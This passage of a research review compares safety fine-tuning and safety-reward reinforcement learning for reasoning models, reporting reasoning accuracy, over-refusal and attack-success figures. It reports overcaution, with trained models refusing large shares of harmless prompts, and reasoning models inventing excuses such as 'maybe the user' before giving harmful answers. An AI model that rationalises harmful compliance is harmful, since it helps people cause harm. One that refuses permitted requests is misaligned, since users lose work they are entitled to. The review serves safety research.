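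OpenAI does use supervised fine-tuning for deliberative alignment, but its models learn from reasoning that a model of the same kind wrote about a policy. That data is very different from the 1,000 copies of the same six-word thought used in this experiment.

Huang and colleagues also trained on harmful requests alone, so the DirectRefusal data gave the model no examples of questions it should answer. NVIDIA and the Shanghai lab kept other tasks in the same run, so an update that damaged reasoning would have lowered the reward on those tasks, a check that the s1.1-32B experiment lacked.

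None of this proves that R1 or o1 paid no tax. It means that the 30.9 points cannot serve as an estimate of it.

### Writing unlike the model's own

Huang and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's model lost much less from training on SafeChain than the other two did. Another model in DeepSeek's R1 family had generated SafeChain's responses, so they probably resembled what DeepSeek's model would have written. Huang and colleagues conjectured that familiar examples do less damage.

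Xie and colleagues tested this with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. Before training, they have the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, handling the chain of thought and the answer separately. They discard rewrites that run too long or comment on the task instead of doing it, and use the original text in those cases. The model then trains on the rewritten examples.

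They applied the method to s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, with three datasets. The figures are average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, and the model scored 57.8% before safety training:

| Dataset | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| R1-ACT (three fixed steps of reasoning) | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| STAR-1 (reasoning over a written policy) | 40.7 | 44.1 |

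Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples reduced the safety tax by more than half and lowered safety only slightly. The average share of safe responses on three tests was 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones. The average accuracy of s1.1-32B fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues fixed the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and varied how many of them the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all of them. With original examples only, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they used more of them. (Both experiments seem to include a run on 600 original examples, and the scores don't match, which is another sign of how much single runs vary.)

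This is good evidence that the text of the safety examples matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that unfamiliarity is the reason. When a model rewrites the DirectRefusal thought 1,000 times, the thoughts become more varied and probably longer, as well as more like the model's own. The added variety or length could also explain the improvement. The table's results fit this explanation, because rewriting helped enormously with the two formulaic datasets and only slightly with STAR-1, which already had full reasoning.

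Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the model refusing problems it could still solve. After training on the original DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B answered only about half of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from all of them, and relied heavily on stock phrases from the training data. Xie and colleagues think these phrases also explain why its answers to maths problems shared so few words with its earlier ones. Refusing a problem is as bad for the user as being unable to solve it, but it should be easier to fix.

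The experiment also used far more safety examples than necessary. With only 10 DirectRefusal examples, the average share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 89.3%. Xie and colleagues infer that the model could already recognize harmful requests and needed only a few examples to start acting on that ability. But even 10 examples caused over-refusal, so using fewer examples does not solve every problem.

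### Letting the model write its own refusals

Lee and colleagues go further and use no outside examples. Their method, ThinkSafe, puts an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes a chain of thought and a refusal, and a safety classifier removes any response that is still unsafe. The model answers harmless requests as usual. They then train the model on the remaining responses to both kinds of request, without the added instruction.

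Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for preferring the model's own text. They measure how far the training examples depart from the model's usual writing with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the safety classifier accepts a share α of the model's ordinary answers to some prompt. Any set of acceptable answers, r, then has a divergence from the original model p of

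KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

where p⁺ is the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable answers. Nobody can avoid the first term. If the model already answers safely half the time, it is 0.69, and if it does so once in a hundred tries, it is 4.6. The second term is zero for the model's own acceptable answers and positive for anything else, such as a teacher's answers. Adding an instruction to refuse changes the answers somewhat, so ThinkSafe does not reach the minimum on harmful prompts, and Lee and colleagues are careful to say that a low divergence does not guarantee good reasoning.

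They compared ThinkSafe with other datasets on seven models, using low-rank fine-tuning, which makes only a restricted change to the weights. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, each with eight answers per question:

| Model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
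| Qwen3 4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 69.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 67.7 | 62.9 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

With ThinkSafe, the models gained about a point in reasoning on average, and the largest loss was one point. They also became safer. For example, harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The reasoning gains might come from the harmless part of the training data rather than from the refusals.

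The table also shows that the safety tax isn't constant. Every dataset, even DirectRefusal, raised the reasoning accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model. DirectRefusal's drawback for that model was instead over-refusal, which rose from 0.4% to 37.6% on the harmless XSTest prompts.

Lee and colleagues' results only partly support the theory about unfamiliar writing. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on safety data written by R1-Distill 1.5B, a model of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. But R1-Distill 1.5B is also a weaker reasoner, and imitating a weak reasoner can itself harm reasoning. STAR-1 is a counterexample to the theory, because training on it left the same Qwen3 model's reasoning unchanged even though its text was much less predictable to the model than ThinkSafe's. STAR-1's perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is) was 7.35, compared with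 1.55 for ThinkSafe.

### STAR-1 and its 1.1 points

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) aimed to avoid the tax by choosing examples carefully. They started with about 41,000 harmful requests and gave each one to DeepSeek-R1 with a written policy for its category, much as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, use of the right policy, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers chose a varied set of 1,000 from those.

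They fine-tuned five reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Safety is the average share of safe responses on four tests, and reasoning is average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 | −3.0 |
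| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 |

The models lost 1.1 points on average. AIME is one of the five benchmarks, and the researchers took a single answer to each question, so one AIME problem moves a model's average by 0.67 points. Missing two more problems by chance would therefore cause a loss larger than the average tax. The largest model's gain is no more reliable, since it comes mainly from HumanEval, a programming test, while its AIME score fell by two problems. The safest reading is that the tax in these runs was small, and that the experiment was not precise enough to show whether it was zero.

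Huang and colleagues also used the largest model in the table. DirectRefusal lowered its GPQA score by 15.2 points, and STAR-1 raised it by 5.0. Both teams used 1,000 examples and five epochs, so neither the model nor the amount of data can explain the difference.

STAR-1 also has drawbacks. Two models fine-tuned on it answered only 68.9% of harmless XSTest prompts. Adding up to 915 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones raised this to 78.1% and slightly improved reasoning, but the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

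### How much the model should think about safety

STAR-1's success might suggest that safety examples need long, careful reasoning. A study that appeared at ACL, a major conference on language technology, in July 2026 found otherwise. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones, varying only the kind of response. The table averages their results over the four models:

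| Safety examples | Reasoning accuracy | Successful attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 58.8 | 2.0 |
| R1's ordinary safe responses | 64.0 | 40.8 | 1.9 |
| Long reasoning, with an improved prompt | 62.7 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Short reasoning | 63.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| A checklist of eight kinds of harm | 64.1 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| A fixed refusal with no reasoning | 56.0 | 31.5 | 4.8 |

Short reasoning and the checklist made the models about as safe as long reasoning did, with slightly higher reasoning accuracy. The safety tax was at most one or two points, except when the examples contained no reasoning.

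R1's ordinary responses were much less useful, although a classifier had judged every one of them safe. Zhang and colleagues found that in many of them, R1 rejected the harmful request in its reasoning but considered going along with harmless-looking parts of the jailbreak, such as playing a character. When the researchers also removed examples like these, the share of attacks that succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45% to 21%.

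Leaving out the reasoning affected the models differently. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed strong on MATH-500, but its score on LiveCodeBench dropped from 63.9% to 25.9%. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500, while its programming score rose a little. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its reasoning ability but became no safer. General damage to reasoning would probably lower both maths and programming scores, so it seems more likely that the first two models learned to skip their chain of thought on some kinds of question, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

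DirectRefusal's six-word thought is almost no reasoning, so the same thing may have happened to s1.1-32B. It lost 43 points on MATH-500, close to the 40 that DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost here.

### Changing less of the model

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) left the text of the DirectRefusal safety examples unchanged and instead changed how the model learned from them. They suspected that refusing is a simple behaviour that needs only a small change to the weights, and that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights much more than necessary.

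They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a restricted update. A layer's weights form a matrix W, and the new matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

where B and A are two thin matrices, α is a scaling constant (unrelated to the α above), and r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the update can change W. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers separately. With a rank of 1, B and A have 5,000 numbers each, so training adjusts only 10,000.

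Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned three of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but reduced their reasoning accuracy. LoRA with a rank of 1 made them about as safe and kept their maths, science and programming scores close to the original. A few scores fell slightly, such as the 8-billion-parameter model's on AIME, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Full fine-tuning had changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions.

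They also analyzed a simplified linear model to explain when this should work. If the safety task needs a rank of r_s and the developer allows a larger rank r, the damage to the original ability is at most roughly proportional to

(r − r_s) / d

where d measures how many directions the original ability is spread over. Unneeded rank does harm, but less harm to an ability that is spread widely. Reasoning is plausibly such an ability. Following simple instructions may not be, and LoRA indeed failed to give a good balance when they tried it on a small chat model.

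The theory could explain why Lee and colleagues got a different result. They also used LoRA for DirectRefusal, but with a rank of 32 and on different layers, and the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model still lost almost five points. In their runs, the model also refused half of the harmless XSTest prompts. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's two safety benchmarks would not reveal this problem because they contain only harmful requests.

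A simpler way to change the model less is to lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates on the 7-billion-parameter model and got the best balance at 0.000005. Higher rates markedly reduced reasoning accuracy and also made the model less safe. Huang and colleagues had used 0.00005, ten times as high, as did Xie and colleagues in their full fine-tuning. The original STAR-1 study used 0.00001. This difference may explain why s1.1-7B lost 17 points when Xie and colleagues trained it on STAR-1, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost only 3 in the original study, though the two models also learned to reason differently.

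A gentle update can also fail to make the model safer. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the original DirectRefusal examples with a memory-saving version of LoRA, its scores on all three tests of safe responses did not change. Its reasoning accuracy also stayed at 58%, so the result doesn't show that this method can improve safety without the tax.

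## Experiments that add a safety reward to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on safety examples can reduce a model's reasoning ability greatly or hardly at all, depending on the examples. A safety reward might have a different effect, and several academic groups have tested one on open models, most of them small. Their results are easier to interpret alongside runs that reward only correct answers, because if those runs leave a model's refusals intact, there is little for a safety reward to fix.

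### Reasoning training without a safety reward

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compares eight models before and after training on maths or code. Six went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the other two, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, were fine-tuned to imitate worked solutions. Each model answered about 1,400 harmful prompts, and a classifier judged the answers. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after fine-tuning.

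The average for reinforcement learning hides a split between models. These are the percentages of harmful answers on the largest of the five tests, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1 | 28.2 |
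| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The improvement comes entirely from a specialised maths model that gave harmful answers most of the time before training. The "Instruct" models are ordinary chat models that already refused harmful requests, and all three runs that started from an Instruct model made it slightly more harmful. Only the change in the 32-billion-parameter model is clearly larger than the noise, and it is still far smaller than the damage from fine-tuning.

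But reinforcement learning also improved that model's math much less. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 4 to 5 problems out of 30, while OpenThinker solved 18 and s1.1 solved 16. Reinforcement learning may have preserved safety partly because it changed the model so little.

The researchers also give a mathematical argument. They treat the model as choosing a path r, a general line of reasoning, before it writes an answer. Let p(r) be the original probability of a path, g(r) the chance that it leads to a correct answer, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is then

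p*(r) = p(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training favors the paths that succeed. If s(r) is the chance that a path is safe and w(r) stands for exp(g(r)/β), the change in the model's overall safety is

Cov(s, w) / mean(w)

with the covariance and the mean taken over the original model's paths. If safe paths succeed no more or less often than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. This holds automatically for a request such as how to steal wallets, because a maths reward is zero there on every path.

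The argument is weak because it relies on optimizing each prompt separately, which excludes by assumption the effect the experiment was meant to measure. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on maths can change the answer about wallets even though that answer never earns a reward.

A second formula gives an upper bound on the change when the covariance isn't zero, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. The 7-billion-parameter runs used a β of 0.0001, and with that value the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the most successful path. If the original model took that path one time in 100, the bound is about 10, even though the quantity cannot change by more than 1.

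In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found much more damage. They gave nine reasoning models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreaks. The models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, although their reasoning training had covered only subjects like maths, science and code. The ordinary models they were built from had given harmful answers less than 5% of the time.

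The models often described a request as harmful and then made up an excuse for it. When a prompt asked how to steal shoppers' credit card details, s1.1-7B wrote that this was a serious crime, suggested that the user might be a security professional, and then produced the plan. Such excuses came before 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach found none of the phrases typical of these excuses, such as "maybe the user", in the data used to train s1.1 to reason.

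To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers stopped the model after a sentence containing one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences moved the model's internal activations towards compliance and away from its representation of harm. The rewritten sentences had almost no effect on either.

As a remedy, Yong and Bach added safety examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B, then retrained from the original chat model. With only 50 safety examples, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its maths and science scores. In about 37% of its safe responses, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

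Both studies found fine-tuned s1.1 models unsafe. Their findings on reinforcement learning differ, but Yong and Bach tested only two models whose developers used that method alone. One, from NVIDIA, started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, so the fine-tuning may have made it less safe. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, was trained on about 47,000 maths problems and is a real counterexample.

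The tests differ too. Yong and Bach count an answer as harmful if it contains one useful detail, while the classifier in the other study does not flag vague or minimal help. Yong and Bach also limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens. Reinforcement learning on maths and code seems to erode safety less than imitating worked solutions does, but a developer cannot rely on it to preserve refusals.

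### Mixing harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts

In July 2025, Kim and colleagues published TARS, one of the first open recipes for using reinforcement learning to train models to reason about safety. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba's Qwen family and briefly fine-tuned it on about 3,600 responses from DeepSeek-R1, which taught it to write a chain of thought. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts made up of harmful requests, ordinary requests, and ambiguous requests that look dangerous but are harmless.

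The reward is a product of two parts:

- for a harmful prompt, r = r_format × r_safety
- for any other prompt, r = r_format × r_helpful

The format reward is 1 if the response correctly marks the start and end of its chain of thought and 0 otherwise. The safety reward is 1 minus the harm score from OpenAI's moderation service, or 1 if that score is below 0.1. Because the two rewards are multiplied, a perfect refusal with a missing marker earns 0, while correctly formatted instructions for stealing wallets with a harm score of 0.7 earn 0.3.

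The helpfulness reward is meant to keep the model reasoning. In the run on harmful prompts alone, the average response shrank to about 350 tokens. With more harmless prompts in the mixture, responses stayed longer, including the reasoning before refusals. The trained model also reasoned longer about less clear-cut requests, averaging 457 tokens on questions that call for professional advice, compared with 290 on requests for hate speech.

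Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three other ways of training on the same prompts: fine-tuning on R1's responses, direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse responses), and reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. They repeated each method with five different shares of harmful prompts. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. Reinforcement learning without a chain of thought did better than fine-tuning with one, so the training method mattered at least as much as the chain of thought.

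A larger share of harmful prompts made TARS safer but also increased over-refusal and shortened the reasoning. Adding ambiguous prompts reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe. The mix of prompts had little effect on the safety of the fine-tuned models, which tended to overfit to the kinds of prompts in their training data.

The initial fine-tuning had to be light. When fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the data, the model wrote more confident safety reasoning but explored less during reinforcement learning and reached a narrower range of trade-offs.

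TARS is weaker evidence about the safety tax because its training mixture contained general instructions rather than maths or code problems with verifiable rewards, and longer reasoning is not necessarily more accurate. Kim and colleagues report that TARS generalized better to unrelated tasks than the fine-tuned models and sometimes beat the original chat model. But the original was not a reasoning model, so it had little ability to reason at length that training could have reduced.

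### The same prompts with two training methods

*Beyond SFT* (December 2025) is a more direct test, because it starts with finished reasoning models. Researchers from Michigan State University and IBM trained two copies of each model on the harmful prompts from STAR-1. One copy learned to imitate STAR-1's responses. The other wrote its own responses and learned from a general-purpose reward model's scores, with the REINFORCE++ algorithm. The training included no reasoning problems.

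The safety column gives the percentage of AIR-Bench's risky requests that the model refused:

| Model and training | Safety | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| with fine-tuning | 59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| with reinforcement learning | 66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
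| with fine-tuning | 51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| with reinforcement learning | 58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

Reinforcement learning made both models safer than fine-tuning did, and their average reasoning scores rose by 1.4 and 0.8 points. This is good evidence that a safety reward doesn't have to reduce reasoning ability, even when the training data contains no reasoning problems.

The paper provides weaker evidence that reinforcement learning beats good fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 also left the first model's average reasoning score unchanged, and it raised the second's by half a point. The paper's claim that fine-tuning damages reasoning rests mostly on results from two other datasets. Fine-tuning on one of them, R2D-R1, lowered Qwen3's AIME 2024 score by 14 points.

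The researchers didn't test over-refusal. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, so a model that only refused more often would also score higher. The reward model was trained on general preferences and may score informative responses higher, which would discourage stock refusals. That could also explain why training on harmful prompts alone didn't make the model's reasoning collapse, although it did in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

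### Rewarding harmful thoughts before safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspected that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They examined four open models, including one from OpenAI. The models' reasoning rarely became harmful, and when it did, the answer usually became more harmful too. In mathematics, by contrast, a reasoning model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover.

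Kim and Kumar trained a model, SEAR, to recover from harmful reasoning. It receives one reward for exploring the harmful reading of a request in its chain of thought and another for ending with a safe answer. They hoped that examining the harmful reading would help the model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. RECAP, an earlier method, also trains models to recover from flawed reasoning, but SEAR learns to produce the harmful reasoning itself.

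They started from the lightly fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues had prepared for TARS, and trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. About a tenth of the harmless ones were ambiguous. Each response to a harmful prompt earns two rewards:

r_reasoning = min(harm score of the reasoning, 0.3)

r_answer = 1 − harm score of the answer

The limit of 0.3 stops the model from gaining anything by making its reasoning more and more harmful. Responses to harmless prompts earn a helpfulness reward instead.

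Adding the two rewards and training on the total did not work well. Suppose the model makes three attempts at the wallet request. Two plan the theft in their reasoning, with a harm score of 0.6, and the third reasons harmlessly. Two of the three attempts end with refusals that have a harm score of 0, and one ends with instructions that score 0.8.

| Attempt | r_reasoning | r_answer | Advantage from the total | Advantage for reasoning | Advantage for answer |
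|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the theft, then refuses | 0.3 | 1 | +1.11 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Reasons harmlessly, then refuses | 0 | 1 | +0.20 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| Plans the theft, then explains it | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.31 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

The two attempts that plan the theft contain equally harmful reasoning, yet training on the total encourages it in one and discourages it in the other. Kim and Kumar therefore compute separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, shown in the last two columns. Training then encourages the reasoning in both attempts and, of their two answers, discourages only the dangerous one. However, it also discourages harmless reasoning that led to a refusal, which most developers would find strange.

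They also skip responses whose answer advantage is zero, so the reasoning reward has no effect once all the answers are equally safe. In an earlier version without this rule, answers soon became as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning then spread through the shared weights to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

Kim and Kumar compare models by the quadratic mean of the share of attacks that fail and the share of harmless prompts answered. SEAR scores 0.930, while the same training scores 0.910 with the total reward and 0.892 with only the answer reward. A TARS model with 7 billion parameters scores 0.909. The differences are modest, and the measure is lenient, since a model that refuses everything would score 0.71. But Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four runs for each of the three training methods, which makes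 a lucky run less likely to explain the result.

SEAR also resisted attacks that supply the beginning of its reasoning. When another model began the reasoning with several harmful sentences, SEAR's answers averaged a safety score of 0.90 on the ClearHarm test, compared with 0.87 for the model trained with only the answer reward and 0.61 for Qwen3-1.7B. SEAR's 0.03 lead over the answer-only model is not very convincing, because the moderation service that scored this test also supplied SEAR's training rewards.

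Kim and Kumar report that SEAR kept the best performance on general tasks among the models they compared. Its main drawback is that it can write harmful reasoning before refusing. In one of their examples, the reasoning covers how to obtain explicit photographs and threaten the victim, and SEAR then declines to help. Anyone who runs an open model can read that reasoning. Kim and Kumar accept this because they care mainly about the final answer, but the method is unsuitable for a developer who also wants the chain of thought to be safe.

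### Four safety scores and protected reasoning

Sun and colleagues take the opposite view in SAVeR² (November 2026), which penalizes harmful content anywhere in the response. They trained 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and then the full 671-billion-parameter R1. They first warmed up the models on 100 safety examples, then ran reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful requests and problems in maths, code and other subjects.

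GPT-4o assigns the four safety scores, which each range from 0 to 1 and carry equal weight. Sun and colleagues chose prompts of medium difficulty for each model. With randomly chosen prompts, the reward did not stabilize during training.

They also ran several rival methods on the same models. General ability here is the average of AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, an easier programming test called HumanEval, and MMLU:

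| Training | Safety, 7B | Change in ability, 1.5B | Change in ability, 7B | Change in ability, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | – | – | – |
| STAR-1 fine-tuning | 82.8 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| GRPO, one safety score | 78.7 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| PPO, one safety score | 83.5 | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| AlphaAlign | 67.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 |
| TARS | 73.0 | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

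(PPO is an older algorithm that uses an extra network to predict rewards.)

These results are a useful correction to *Beyond SFT*. Reinforcement learning with a single safety score lowered general ability at every model size, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost almost as much as it did from fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model was the only one that kept much more general ability with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning.

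AlphaAlign did worst in the two larger models, perhaps because a reward that checks only whether the model refused does little to encourage it to keep reasoning. But Sun and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and AlphaAlign's developers might have got better results with their own method. A single AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points, so SAVeR²'s small gains and losses in the table could be due to chance.

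The safety column overstates how well SAVeR² does, because three of its eight measures come from a benchmark that focuses on whether the model's reasoning recognises the risk, which SAVeR² rewards directly. SAVeR² leads PPO by 9.3 points across all eight measures but by only 3.6 on the other five. A separate classifier, Llama Guard, judged several of these tests, so SAVeR² did not do well only by learning to produce responses that GPT-4o rates highly.

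Over-refusal is a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones:

| 7B model | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SAVeR² without the harmless prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with the harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| STAR-1 fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.3% |

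The safety and reasoning scores in the paper's main table match those of the version without the harmless prompts, so the model that kept its reasoning ability and became so safe also refused almost half of the harmless requests in these tests. Adding the harmless prompts halved over-refusal and lowered the safety score by only three points, a tradeoff most developers would accept, but the over-refusal rate was still almost five times the original.

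SAVeR² protects reasoning by mixing in reasoning problems and by removing the part of each safety update that conflicts with them. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered MATH-500 from 93.1% to 90.6% and LiveCodeBench from 33.7% to 30.1%. Keeping the problems but not removing the conflicting part of each update gave 90.6% on MATH-500 and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench. Both techniques seem to help, but the effects are small and each comes from a single comparison.

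Even with both, the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score was six points below its original 39.8%. Most of that drop came before the safety reward, as the score was already down to 34.9% after the warm-up on 100 examples. The drop makes it hard to accept the claim that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the safety tax, although some of the drop may be noise.

Another weakness of the correction is that it removes much of the safety update when safety and reasoning conflict strongly. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues keep only the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety update. The guarantee against harm then covers only the problems that safety training was least likely to damage, and the calculation can leave out the abilities most at risk.

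The run on the full R1, with 15,000 prompts, 500 steps and 1,024 processors, is by far the largest academic experiment of this kind. On the benchmark that examines reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, a small and unsurprising loss of knowledge, but MMLU is a poor test of the long reasoning that R1 is known for. The comparison also includes no version of R1 trained with a simpler safety reward.

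### Why reinforcement learning may cost less than fine-tuning

One explanation is that the model learns from its own writing rather than someone else's. The formula from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* shows how this works with a safety reward. Suppose the model answers the wallet request safely half the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. At the optimum, the share of safe answers rises to 73% with β = 1 and above 99.99% with β = 0.1. For a given β, the probability of every safe answer grows by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of the safe answers don't change.

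As β approaches zero, the result approaches the model's original distribution restricted to safe answers. This distribution minimizes the formula that Lee and colleagues use to justify ThinkSafe, because it makes the model safe with the least change to its writing. Real training only approximates it, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt and training uses only a few samples of the model's own answers.

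The other common explanation is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, but this penalty was weak in these experiments. TARS, SEAR and the smaller SAVeR² runs multiplied the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 0.001, so even a large divergence of 10 would reduce the reward by only 0.01. The penalty also applies only to prompts in the training mixture, so if the mixture contains no maths, nothing directly stops the model's maths from changing.

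Training the model on its own responses is therefore probably the more important of the two. ThinkSafe's small losses support this, since the method uses the model's own refusals without reinforcement learning. Developers may be able to get much of the benefit from better fine-tuning data.

Another possible reason is that under GRPO, the model stops learning from a prompt once all its answers are equally safe. Fine-tuning has no such stopping point. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, each pass through the refusals kept pushing the model towards the same few words, even if it already refused.

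*Beyond SFT* measured how uncertain each model was about its next word at points in its reasoning marked by words like "wait" and "alternatively", where a model often reconsiders. On AIME problems, the average uncertainty was 3.12 in the original model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after fine-tuning. The researchers infer that fine-tuning makes the model explore fewer solutions. However, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than the original despite its lower uncertainty.

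None of these reasons guarantees that a safety reward will preserve a model's reasoning. In the TARS run with only harmful prompts, the model learned entirely from its own responses, with a drift penalty, and still nearly stopped reasoning because it could already write short refusals.

### How much safety training, and when

Only Kim and colleagues varied the share of safety prompts widely within reinforcement learning, and they measured refusals and response length rather than accuracy in maths. Sun and colleagues compared training with and without reasoning problems, but did not try different proportions. There is therefore almost no evidence about how reasoning would differ if safety prompts made up 5% of a batch rather than 30%.

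There is even less evidence about when to add the safety reward. *Beyond SFT* and SAVeR² add it to models that have already learned to reason, and TARS and SEAR add it after a brief round of fine-tuning. None of them adds it during the long run of reinforcement learning that builds the reasoning, which is what NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3, and none compares adding it early with adding it late.

Yong and Bach's remedy, which used fine-tuning, comes closest to testing the effect of timing. They needed only 50 safety examples during reasoning training, while the original STAR-1 study used 1,000 afterwards. This difference doesn't show that timing mattered, because Xie and colleagues got most of the possible improvement in safety from 10 examples after reasoning training, so the STAR-1 study probably didn't need 1,000.

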